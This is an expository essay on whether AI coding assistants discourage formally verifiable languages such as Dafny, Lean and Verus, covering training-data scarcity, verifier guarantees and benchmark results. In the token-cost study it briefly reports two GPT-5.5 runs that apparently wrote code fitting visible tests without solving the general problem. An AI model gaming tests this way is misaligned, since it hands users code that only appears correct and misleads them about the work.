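# Whether AI coding assistants steer developers away from formally verifiable languages

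## What formally verifiable languages are and how assistants might discourage them

A formally verifiable language is a programming language in which a programmer can also write a precise, machine-readable statement of what a program must do, called its *specification*. A machine can then prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. The tool that accepts or rejects a program together with its proof is the *verifier*, and the whole practice is called *formal verification*. The five languages that matter most here are Dafny, F*, Verus, Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Amazon Web Services, for example, used Dafny to rebuild its authorization engine while proving that the engine's behaviour stayed the same (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*). But these languages have tiny communities compared with Python or JavaScript.

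AI coding assistants are language models that write and revise code on request. They learned to program largely from public code, little of which is in formally verifiable languages such as Dafny or Lean. They may therefore write these languages badly and default to popular ones, which could lead to more software that can't be formally verified. How much that would matter depends on what a verifier adds, which a function of a few lines can show.

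### The largest element of a list

This Python function should return the largest number in a list. Three tests follow it.

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

assert largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9
assert largest([7]) == 7
assert largest([2, 2, 5]) == 5
```

All three tests pass, but the function is wrong. On `[-5, -2]` it returns 0, which is not in the list, because `best` starts at 0 and no negative number is greater. A test with only negative numbers would have exposed the mistake, but someone has to think of writing it. More generally, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests can typically reveal a bug but not prove that none remain, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

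In Dafny the function looks like this (an array is a list of fixed length, and `==>` means "implies"):

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= best
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == best
{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= best
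    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == best
  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which means the caller must pass a non-empty array. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which mean that if the precondition is met, no element exceeds `best` and some element equals it when the method returns. These lines make up the specification, and they leave open how the method finds its answer.

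Arrays can have any length, so no tool can try every possible run of the loop. To make a proof possible, the programmer uses the `invariant` lines to supply loop invariants, statements that are true before and after every pass. Together they mean that `best` is the largest element so far. Dafny proves that they hold on entry, when `i` is 1 and the only element so far is `a[0]`. It then proves that each pass preserves them, because `a[i]` becomes the new `best` if it is larger, and otherwise `best` stays the same. When the loop ends, `i` equals `a.Length`, and substituting that value into the last two invariants gives the postconditions. The proof doesn't depend on how many elements the array has or whether they are negative.

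If `best` and the loop index both start at 0, as in the faulty Python function, no choice of invariants will let the code pass verification, because the `exists` postcondition is false for `[-5, -2]`.

### What the verifier does and does not check

Dafny also proves things that nobody wrote into the specification. According to the Dafny tutorial, these include that the program finishes and that it has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array or dividing by zero. Dafny restricts side effects too, so a method may write to an array only if its specification has a `modifies` clause permitting it. Without this rule, a method could satisfy both postconditions by overwriting the whole array with zeros and returning 0.

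The verifier cannot check whether the specification is the right one. Without the `exists` postcondition, a translation of the faulty Python function would pass, because the 0 it returns for `[-5, -2]` is at least as large as every element. The tutorial gives a simpler example, a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A body that always returns 0 verifies. A weak postcondition also affects callers, because Dafny verifies each method separately and uses only the postconditions of the methods it calls. Even with a correct body, Dafny cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3 until the author strengthens the postcondition. The specification of `Largest` also does not limit running time, so a verified version could still be too slow to use.

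Developers also have to interpret a rejection, which can mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that both are right but the proof needs a hint. A post on the Dafny project's blog gives a method for integer square roots that Dafny rejects, although the program and specification are correct, until the line `invariant r*r <= N` is added. Finding such lines takes a background in logic that most developers lack, which the post treats as a barrier to adoption. A model with little Dafny in its training data could also fail to find them, even if its ordinary code is fine.

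### Two families of language

Dafny, Verus and F* pass most of the proof to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether logical formulas hold. The programmer writes the specification and any hints the solver needs. In Verus, which extends Rust, the programmer writes both in the program itself, using Rust syntax. Proving postconditions can still be challenging, according to the Verus guide.

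This convenience requires trusting a long chain of software, which Nezamabadi and colleagues describe for Dafny. One tool translates the program into Boogie, an intermediate language, and generates verification conditions, which are formulas that, if true, should guarantee that the program meets its specification. The solver Z3 then tries to prove each formula. A separate compiler turns the program into C# or another language so that it can run. Neither the verifier nor the compiler has been proved correct, and researchers have found soundness bugs in both, meaning errors that undermine the guarantee. Gladshtein and Leino, in *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, start from the same weakness, that a verifier's result can be trusted only if the verification conditions are sound. Nezamabadi and colleagues are building verified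 replacements, so far for a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursive calls.

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants. The user defines a function, states its correctness as a separate theorem, and builds the proof from tactics, which are commands that each reduce what is left to prove. To prove that a function returns the largest element of a list, the user might use induction, first proving the one-element case and then, for a longer list, handling separately the cases where the new element is and isn't larger than the largest of the rest. According to the Dafny blog, the user is entirely responsible for such proofs, though this is a slight overstatement because some tactics prove whole goals by computation. In CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that seL4, an operating-system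 kernel with 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, required 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

This labour reduces what a reader has to trust, because a small program called the kernel checks every proof, however a tactic produced it. Lean now ships with four other kernels besides the official one, so a sceptical reader can check a proof with all of them. According to the Lean reference manual, the reader must still trust some things, including the logic itself and their own understanding of what the theorem means. The manual's definition of a possibly "malicious" proof includes unreviewed AI-written ones, for which the developers recommend their strictest check. Kernels have also had bugs. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed one that let a malicious program get the official kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including false ones.

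The families overlap. In F*, an SMT solver proves many goals, and users can also build proofs interactively with tactics.

In either family of languages, the guarantee covers only what the theorems cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes used an AI agent to attack a Lean version of the compression library zlib, whose central theorem is that decompression exactly undoes compression. About 105 million runs on malformed inputs found no memory errors in the application code, but they exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, on which every Lean program depends, and a crash in an archive parser for which nobody had written a theorem.

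### Degrees of checking

There are several stages between a handful of tests and a full proof. ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) distinguishes linting (tools that flag suspicious patterns), static types and formal methods. With static types, the compiler rejects a call that passes text to a function that expects numbers, whereas Python raises that error only when the line runs.

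Rust's compiler goes further by tracking which part of a program owns each piece of memory and which parts may borrow it. Outside code that the author has marked `unsafe`, this rules out dangling pointers and data races, two of the faults listed in Rust's *Behavior considered undefined*. These checks are a large gain for developers coming from C. Python already manages memory automatically, so developers coming from it benefit more from Rust's static types and safer concurrency.

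Neither move amounts to formal verification. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* leaves deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow and plain logic errors outside the language's guarantees, and the Rust project's guide to unsafe code adds, deadpan, deleting the production database. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, in *Verus*, built their tool to prove correctness properties beyond what Rust's types cover. The faulty function that starts from 0 makes a convenient gauge:

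| Check | Does it stop the faulty function? |
|---|---|
| Tests | Only if some test has nothing but negative numbers |
| Static types | No |
| Ordinary Rust | No |
| Dafny, no postconditions | No, though it proves that the function stays inside the array and finishes |
| Dafny, `forall` postcondition only | No |
| Dafny, both postconditions | Yes |

The language sets a ceiling on how much a machine can check, and the specification decides how much of that a given program gets.

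### The worry in four links

Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, describes a recurring concern that models will push developers towards the tools best represented in training data. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, frame it as a feedback loop in which the rich get richer: languages with plenty of data get better AI support, which attracts users, who write more code for later models to train on. For verifiable languages, the argument has four links:

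1. Models have little text in these languages to train on.
2. So they write these languages worse, or at higher cost, than popular ones.
3. So assistants and developers pick popular languages.
4. So the resulting software is less checkable than it would have been.

According to the Dafny blog, there are orders of magnitude fewer programs in Dafny than in Python. Deciding which text to count as training data for a verifiable language is harder. Verus borrows Rust's syntax, so ordinary Rust code should help a model with everything except the proofs. A Lean proof about prime numbers is written in Lean but may do little to help a model prove programs correct. Scarce training text would not make assistants worse at these languages if skill carried over well from other languages, or if model developers could generate the missing text.

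Scarce training data is at least a plausible reason why assistants might produce worse code at higher cost in verifiable languages. Microsoft's *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) describes this problem in small special-purpose languages, where a model that has seen few examples fills the gaps with constructs from similar-looking languages or with functions that do not exist. A lower success rate in Dafny than in Python would not be enough to show that verifiable languages have the same problem. A Dafny solution has to include a proof, while a Python solution only has to pass some tests, so the lower rate might reflect the harder task instead of the scarce training data. A fair comparison uses the same problems in each language and measures writing the program separately from proving it. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) compares ordinary languages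 on the same problems, using a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline number of tokens, the units of text a model produces. An even better test would be to train one model with and without extra Dafny text and see whether the gap between Dafny and other languages changes.

If assistants did about as well in verifiable languages as in mainstream ones, at a similar price, that would count against this link. So would a gap that closes from one generation of models to the next while the supply of human-written code barely grows. Willison doubts that the concern still holds, because he has seen coding agents (models that write, run and revise code over many steps) do well with tools too new to be in any training data, once the agents had read the documentation. But that is one developer's experience with new tools and libraries, and a language that needs an invariant for nearly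 every loop is a harder case.

Willison also separates how well a model handles a technology from whether it recommends that technology. A model could write excellent Lean on request yet never propose it. Evidence for the link about choice therefore has to cover which language a model uses when the request names none, especially where correctness is at stake, and what developers then do. *A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries* (2025) points out that many end users lack the expertise to judge whether a recommended language is appropriate. For these users, the model's default may determine which language they use.

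Trends among developers are harder to interpret. Python was popular long before assistants existed, and Gu and colleagues concede that separating the effect of AI from that earlier popularity remains an open question. Most people who ask an assistant for a Python script would never have written it in Dafny. The relevant cases are developers who would have used a verifiable language but chose another because of an assistant. Growing use of Lean, Dafny or Verus among people who work with assistants would be evidence against such an effect.

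ploeh blog argues that code no human reads should be in a language with as many guardrails as possible, but that JavaScript or Python will probably win anyway. A shift to popular languages makes software less checkable only if code in those languages can't be formally verified. Verus already supports proofs about Rust code, and Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. Assistants that moved developers from Python to ordinary Rust would also increase checking, even without formal verification. To show that assistants make software less checkable by favoring popular languages, we would need examples of software that would have had a machine-checked proof but now ships without one. Counting programs by language can't provide this evidence, because a Dafny program with an empty specification adds to Dafny's total but can still return a wrong answer, such as 0 for `[-5, -2]`.

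## How much training text each language has

Outsiders cannot check how much Dafny or Lean went into the leading models. Even companies that release a model's weights have not disclosed its training data, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024). The best substitute is The Stack, a series of open datasets of public code, most of it from GitHub. Wu, Anderson and Guha, in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, assume that private collections have a similar mix of languages. That is plausible for ordinary code, but a company can give a rare language extra weight. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that the open model's developers gave rare languages no such weight and sampled code roughly in proportion to volume, so Python made up 7.9% of the training mix and Lean 0.012%.

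### The counts

After deduplication, The Stack v2 contains 548 GB of Java and 233 GB of Python. Lozhkov and colleagues filtered this code further to make a training set with about 200 GB of each language and 12 GB of Rust. Wu and colleagues report these filtered sizes as the sizes after deduplication, and say there is less OCaml than Rust. The breakdown published by Lozhkov and colleagues covers 32 popular languages, which include neither OCaml nor any formally verifiable language.

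StarCoder used an older and smaller version of The Stack, but its breakdown includes OCaml and Lean. It has no entry for Rocq, Dafny or F*, though the underlying data may still have included them, because the developers picked only 86 of 358 languages. They also sorted files by extension, which works badly for Rocq because it shares the `.v` extension with the hardware language Verilog. *Llemma* (2023), which describes a language model for mathematics, took Rocq, Lean and several other languages directly from GitHub because The Stack had barely any files for them or mostly the wrong ones. Verus programs are stored in Rust files, so a count by extension includes them under Rust.

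The better figures for these languages come from researchers who studied one language at a time. *Rango* (2024) describes a collection of proofs from open-source GitHub projects written mainly in Rocq, and *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (2024) describes a similar collection for F*. For *DafnyBench* (2024), researchers downloaded every public Dafny file on GitHub up to the end of 2023. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives a total for nearly all open-source systems verified with Verus. For Lean, *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured Mathlib, the community's shared mathematics library.

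| Language | In StarCoder's data, after deduplication | Larger or more specific count |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 64.3 GB, 13.0 million files | 191.6 GB in the 2023 training set (Lozhkov and colleagues) |
| Java | 89.3 GB, 20.2 million files | 199.7 GB in the same set |
| Rust | 9.5 GB, 1.4 million files | 12.4 GB in the same set |
| OCaml | 1.1 GB, 160,000 files | none |
| Lean | 0.1 GB, 17,000 files | 2.36 million lines in Mathlib alone, 2026 (Asher and Pellegrino) |
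| Rocq | not listed | 196,929 theorems from 2,226 repositories, 2023 (*Rango*) |
| Dafny | not listed | about 5,000 distinct files, 2023 (*DafnyBench*) |
| F* | not listed | about 940,000 lines from 12 projects, 2024 (*Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*) |
| Verus | not listed | under 200,000 lines from 8 systems, 2026 (*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*) |

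The units differ, but assuming a rough average of 40 bytes per line, the F* collection comes to about 0.04 GB and the Verus code to less than 0.01 GB, so there is thousands of times more Python than either. In January 2025, GitHub had 409 repositories with Dafny code and over 15 million with Python, according to *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025).

### Why volume is only part of the scarcity

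Much of the Dafny code on GitHub is of little use for learning to verify programs. *DafnyBench* started with about 15,000 files, and removing near-duplicates left about 5,000. Removing files that Dafny 4.3.0 could not verify, along with one set that was already a benchmark, left 1,112. A third of those had no postconditions (`ensures` clauses), and others had no assertions or invariants to help the verifier. Only 556 files had both postconditions and some of these hints. *Re:Form* (2025) also searched widely and kept only about 1,200 samples after cleaning.

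Lean has far more text that passes its checker, but most of it proves mathematics. Its mathematics library, Mathlib, is 48 times the size of CSLib, the main human-written Lean library for computer science, which has 49,000 lines. Training on Mathlib gives a model few examples of proofs about loops over arrays like the one in `Largest`. The available test problems are also skewed toward mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues list one set of 98,734 theorems from Mathlib, while the largest set they list for verifying existing programs in Dafny, Verus or Lean has 782 problems.

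Finished code also leaves out most of the work that produced it. A verified Dafny file contains the invariant that succeeded, but not the ones that failed or the error messages that led from one to the next. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean library of 126,367 lines that took 2,778 commits (saved changes) over 110 days. The Stack v3, which Hugging Face released in 2026, takes a single snapshot of each repository, so it would keep only one version of such a library. StarCoder's training data did include some commits, but developers seldom commit proof attempts that fail within seconds.

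Rocq can recover some of the missing steps by replaying a finished proof and showing what remained to be proved at each point. Each of those intermediate statements comes with its own proof. *RocqStar* (2025) used this method to expand its dataset about fourfold, to 76,524 statements. The method recovers only the steps of successful proofs, so it can't teach a model to recognise a dead end.

Large examples are also rare. *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o* (Zhang, Wang and Sun, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from the small amount of F* text overall, because models lack whole projects from which to learn more intricate reasoning. Small programs are a poor substitute. In Verus, proof tasks taken from real systems have files averaging 947 lines, against 32 for a standard set of small algorithms, and about 50 times as much specification. The proofs are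 also of a different kind, with loop invariants appearing in fewer than 10% of the real-system tasks but in 46% and 79% of the programs in two earlier training sets built from small examples. A model trained on small examples could therefore get very good at finding invariants and still have seen little of what verifying a storage system requires.

### When old text stops working

Text in these languages also goes out of date, sometimes quickly. The clearest case is Lean, whose fourth version is not compatible with its third. Here is the same one-line proof in both:

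```lean
-- Lean 3
theorem swap_sum (a b : nat) : a + b = b + a :=
begin
  exact nat.add_comm a b,
end

-- Lean 4
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

Both versions express the same idea, but Lean 4 rejects the first. Mathlib's contributors moved the library to Lean 4 in 2023, when it had about a million lines, according to *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026). StarCoder's Lean files come from a collection that stops in 2022, so most of them are presumably written in Lean 3. A model trained on both Lean 3 and Lean 4 has to distinguish them, and more Lean 3 text could make that harder.

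Smaller upgrades break things as well. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive of Lean projects that AI agents keep compatible with new releases of Lean and Mathlib. The archive's records show how many projects stopped compiling at each of six upgrades:

| Lean upgrade | Projects tested | Projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
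| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

A single renamed lemma can make a project fail, so most of the text in a failing project may still be valid. But a model can't distinguish the valid lines from the invalid ones using an old file alone.

Rocq has the same problem. Rango's dataset leaves out files that did not work with version 8.18. *Enhancing Formal Theorem Proving* (2024) describes another dataset, whose code was never run before release, and warns that some of it may not work with the latest version. The change of name from Coq is another nuisance, because nearly all older text uses the old name. Older text also doesn't mention new features. Lean's `mvcgen`, which turns a claim about an imperative program into smaller statements to prove, was new when Bursuc and colleagues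 tried it in 2025. It brings Lean closer to Dafny's way of working, but a model trained before then would have had almost no text about it to learn from.

### How a model can do well with little text

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could write good Verus proofs for real systems, even though Verus has the least code of the five languages. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* suggests that the model drew on its deep knowledge of Rust and general knowledge of program correctness. This explanation was not tested, but it fits the paper's observation that smaller and cheaper models, with less knowledge to transfer, did much worse.

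A model can carry over syntax, common algorithms and habits of reasoning from a related language. Someone who knows why a Dafny loop needs an invariant already understands most of what Verus requires, which ordinary Rust or Python code can't teach. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (2025) attributes models' mistakes in Verus and in Nagini, a verifier for Python, to unfamiliarity with the tools. Python is one of the languages models know best, so a popular host language is clearly not enough.

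Training on a similar language can also cause errors. *AutoVerus* (2024) reports that GPT-4o often wrote `seq[..x]` for the first `x` elements of a sequence, which is normal in Rust but invalid for Verus's own sequence type. Models also called ordinary Rust functions inside proof code, where Verus doesn't allow them. These errors come from applying Rust's rules to Verus, and more Rust text would not obviously fix them.

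Documentation placed in the prompt is a better remedy for that. A page or two can explain how Verus sequences work, which names changed in the last Lean release, or how to use `mvcgen`, whatever the model's training data contained. An experiment in *KVerus* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. Without its Verus component, which apparently supplies knowledge about the tool itself, the system solved 4 of 85 tasks in one set instead of 54, and 88 of 150 in another instead of 110.

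But a manual explains what an invariant is, not which one a particular loop needs. Large libraries are also far too big for a prompt. Mathlib has 254,173 declarations, so something has to pick out the few lemmas that might help, and doing that well can require already having some idea of the proof.

The remaining source of help is the compiler or verifier, whose messages a coding agent can read as it works. These messages are always up to date, so they are especially useful against version drift. They are also good for catching invented function names and bad syntax. How much they reveal about a proof depends on the language. Lean shows exactly what is left to prove after each tactic. Dafny can point to the postcondition it failed to prove but does not supply the missing invariant.

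Because of these aids, the amount of training text alone is a poor predictor of how well a model writes a language. One team building a Dafny-based prototype saw a large rise in syntactically correct Dafny when it switched from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although there was almost no Dafny to train on at the time. The newer model may have seen more of the little Dafny that existed, or it may have been better at generalising.

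### Are AI-written proofs filling the gap?

AI systems are now adding Lean text faster than people are. Asher and Pellegrino measured four libraries that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. Together they have about 10.9 million lines, more than four times as many as Mathlib, though one of the four is a collection of overlapping projects. The largest, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million. Of the 211 projects in Ilin's archive, AI wrote 102, people wrote 70, and the rest are mixed. Ilin notes that Mathlib still grows only linearly because people review every addition.

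Most of this is also mathematics, but CSLib Frontier, an AI-written extension of CSLib, has 1.8 million lines, 37 times as many as CSLib itself. It is the most direct sign that Lean's shortage of computer science code could ease. Lean still has far less code than popular languages. At 40 bytes a line, all four libraries total about 0.4 GB, several hundred times less than the Python in The Stack v2's training set.

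AI-written proofs have one advantage over AI-written Python as training text, because the checker has already rejected the invalid ones. Their style may be less helpful. Asher and Pellegrino found that AI-written proofs are longer than human-written ones and establish more facts inside a single proof, where other proofs can't use them. The AI-written libraries mark 14 to 37% of their declarations as private, against 1 to 4% in the human-written ones. A model trained on them might get better at finishing an isolated proof than at building a library that others can extend. Some of the difference in the proofs comes from their purpose, since Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs looks similar, but that archive has few private declarations.

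Nothing on this scale is documented for ordinary projects in the other four languages. In early 2026 the Verus researchers expected verified Verus code to stay below a million lines in total for the next couple of years. They considered that too little to train a language model, so they generated 6.9 million verified programs.

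## How models handle ordinary programming in less common languages

If rarity alone made a language much harder for models, they would do badly in a language like OCaml even at routine tasks, where the code must pass tests but needs no proof.

OCaml, a relative of F* and Rocq, is only moderately rare, since StarCoder's training data had far less OCaml than Python but much more OCaml than Lean. Researchers have studied extreme rarity by using languages that almost nobody writes.

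### One hundred problems in four languages

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compares Python, Java, Rust and OCaml on 100 problems from programming contests. (The title is a joke about employees who waste tokens to meet company targets for AI use.) Five models attempted every problem in every language, for a total of 2,000 runs. The models were two fairly small open-weight models (Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6), a larger open-weight model (GLM-5.2), and two commercial models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

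Each model worked as an agent in a container with a compiler, a working project configuration and all the tests for the problem. Its instructions were to submit as soon as a test script passed. A run ended when the agent submitted, reached 40 turns or ran for ten minutes.

In the table below, a problem counts as solved if any version of the program passed every test, even if the agent later broke it. The last three columns give output tokens as a multiple of the number used in Python.

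| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in OCaml | Tokens, Java | Tokens, Rust | Tokens, OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 62% | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 84% | 77% | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 99% | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97% | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 95% | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Only Gemma lost much accuracy in OCaml. Qwen lost seven points, and the differences for the other three models are small enough to be due to chance. But every model used more tokens in OCaml than in Python, from 1.28 times as many for Sonnet to 1.69 times as many for Qwen.

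These multiples come from a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that Wu and colleagues fitted separately for each AI model. It splits the logarithm of a run's token count into four parts:

```
log(tokens) = Python baseline + language effect + problem effect + leftover variation
```

The problem effect is the same in all four languages, so a hard problem raises the expected token count in each. The language effect is the average difference from Python on the same problem. Because the model uses logarithms, that difference corresponds to a ratio of token counts. An effect of 0.26 means about 1.30 times as many tokens, whether the problem takes 600 tokens in Python or 60,000.

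Differences between problems account for 73 to 97% of the variation in token counts, depending on the AI model. All four languages had the same 100 problems, so ignoring these differences wouldn't favour any language, but it would make the comparison much less precise. Even after adjusting for these differences, Gemma's figures for Java and Rust are too uncertain to distinguish from its figure for Python.

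The Java column shows that most models also use more tokens in Java than in Python. Rarity can't explain this, because public collections of code contain at least as much Java as Python. GPT-5.5 used 1.30 times as many tokens in Java as in Python, the same ratio as for OCaml, so its extra token use seems to come from working in any language other than Python.

Dividing each model's OCaml figure by its Java figure gives a rough estimate of how much difficulty rarity adds, though the two languages differ in more than popularity. The result is about 1.7 for Gemma, 1.4 for Qwen, 1.15 for GLM, 1.1 for Sonnet and 1.0 for GPT-5.5. Rarity therefore appears to add a lot of difficulty for the two small models and almost none for the best ones.

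### Where the extra tokens went

Longer programs explain very little of the difference in token use between OCaml and Python. Across Gemma, Qwen and GLM, the median finished program had 272 tokens in OCaml and 190 in Python, while the median run used 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. Program length therefore accounts for roughly 80 of the about 4,200 extra tokens. Length could matter more for GPT-5.5, whose median run used only 965 tokens in OCaml and 643 in Python.

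To find out what the agents were doing with the rest, Wu and colleagues tested every intermediate version of every program. They also had a language model label the work between consecutive versions and reviewed the labels by hand.

Gemma struggled mostly with OCaml's syntax and types. Of its failed versions, 92% did not compile, so the tests could rarely show whether its algorithm was right. It made 1,196 revisions that left a failing program's test results unchanged, and nearly a third of these were byte-for-byte identical to code it had already tried. On one problem, Gemma made 14 revisions that didn't change the test results before it identified the actual error. The same algorithm then passed every test.

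Better models had much less trouble with OCaml. Gemma spent about 41% of its output tokens recovering from errors in OCaml, against 13% in Python. For GPT-5.5 the shares were about 12% and 8%, and Sonnet spent a smaller share on errors in OCaml than in Python. GPT-5.5 still had more trouble with its first version in OCaml. Its first version passed every test in 90 of the 100 Python runs, but in 27 OCaml runs it was stuck from the first version.

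The token figures probably understate the OCaml penalty for the small models. Gemma ran out of turns in 22 OCaml runs and Qwen in 11, but neither ran out in any other language. Those runs used fewer tokens than they would have needed to finish. Gemma also spent many tokens on unnecessary changes to Python programs that already worked, which makes its OCaml token use look lower by comparison.

The models used some of the extra tokens on OCaml problems to write and run Python. GPT-5.5 ran Python code while working on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems, sometimes for a quick calculation and sometimes for a full prototype. On one problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns experimenting in Python and then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. This is a sensible way to work out an algorithm in a language the model knows well, but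 it doesn't help the agent fix OCaml type errors.

The ranking of languages can also change when all tokens are counted instead of those in a typical run. Including tokens from failed runs, Gemma used 45,390 tokens per solved problem in OCaml and 31,768 in Python. GPT-5.5 used 2,181 in OCaml and 1,998 in Python, and its highest figure was 2,630 in Rust. Sonnet's highest was 6,099 in Python, compared with 5,648 in OCaml. A few very long runs dominate these totals, so with 100 problems per language the order could easily change. The multiples in the table are a better guide to how many extra tokens a typical run uses, but customers pay for all the tokens.

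Contest problems are a narrow test because they are short, self-contained and need hardly any libraries. Library support may be the greatest weakness of a language with a small community. The agents could also see every test, so they could have written code that passed those tests without solving the general problem. Wu and colleagues looked for this and found it in only two runs, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem.

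### Languages with almost no public code

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) examines what happens when a model has seen almost nothing of a language, which OCaml can't show. It uses four esoteric languages, invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands and no variables or functions. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid of characters. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

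Six agents attempted the same 80 problems in each language. These were standard exercises, such as sorting integers or finding a greatest common divisor, which models solve almost perfectly in Python or JavaScript. The agents had a short reference guide to the language and could run their programs without limit. They then had three chances to pass six hidden tests, and learned only how many they had passed.

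| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, so a model can now be accurate even in languages with almost no public code. Most of the other agents were far less accurate in these languages, which their scores on ordinary programming did little to predict. All six agents scored between 73 and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in Python projects. Kimi K2.5 scored 77% there but averaged 11% on the esoteric languages.

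These languages are also awkward by design. In the table, five of the six agents solved more than 80% of the Whitespace problems, even though Whitespace is about as obscure as the others and its code is invisible on a screen. Whitespace works like a fairly conventional machine language, with a stack, labels and jumps, whereas Brainfuck forces the programmer to build even multi-digit addition out of single steps along a tape. Much of the failure in the right-hand columns therefore probably comes from the difficulty of the language and not from its rarity. Dafny and Lean have variables, functions and types, so they are much less awkward than Brainfuck for ordinary programming.

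The strongest agents often wrote programs in another language to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two integers, it first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed, and it reused parts of that generator on later problems. When Sharma and colleagues banned metaprogramming, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. They enforced the ban partly by removing access to the command line, so some of the drop may come from losing other tools. GPT-5.4 did about as well with generators written in JavaScript or Rust as with ones in Python.

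Could a weaker agent simply borrow the idea? Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on what Opus had done, and then a small library of working Python helper code as well. The library contained no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
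| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice barely helped, while the library brought Sonnet level with Opus. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the method once someone had built the parts, but couldn't reliably build them themselves. Haiku couldn't use the parts even when they were supplied. It solved almost nothing when it could run code only three times per problem, and hardly more with no limit, whereas Opus improved a lot when the limit was removed.

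The argument that documentation and error messages can replace training text holds for a strong model, but a weaker one may make no progress with the same material. It may gain more from good libraries, but languages with small communities tend to have fewer of them.

A generator would probably help less in Dafny or Lean. It helps in Brainfuck by supplying named variables and reusable functions, which Dafny and Lean already have.

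### Whole programs in Lean and Rocq

Short exercises don't show whether an agent can build a substantial program in a rare language. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write chess engines in 17 languages, including the formal verification languages Lean, Rocq and Why3. A chess engine makes a good test because other programs can check that its moves are legal and measure how well it plays. One developer ran all the sessions, asking for an engine and later for improvements, without suggesting algorithms.

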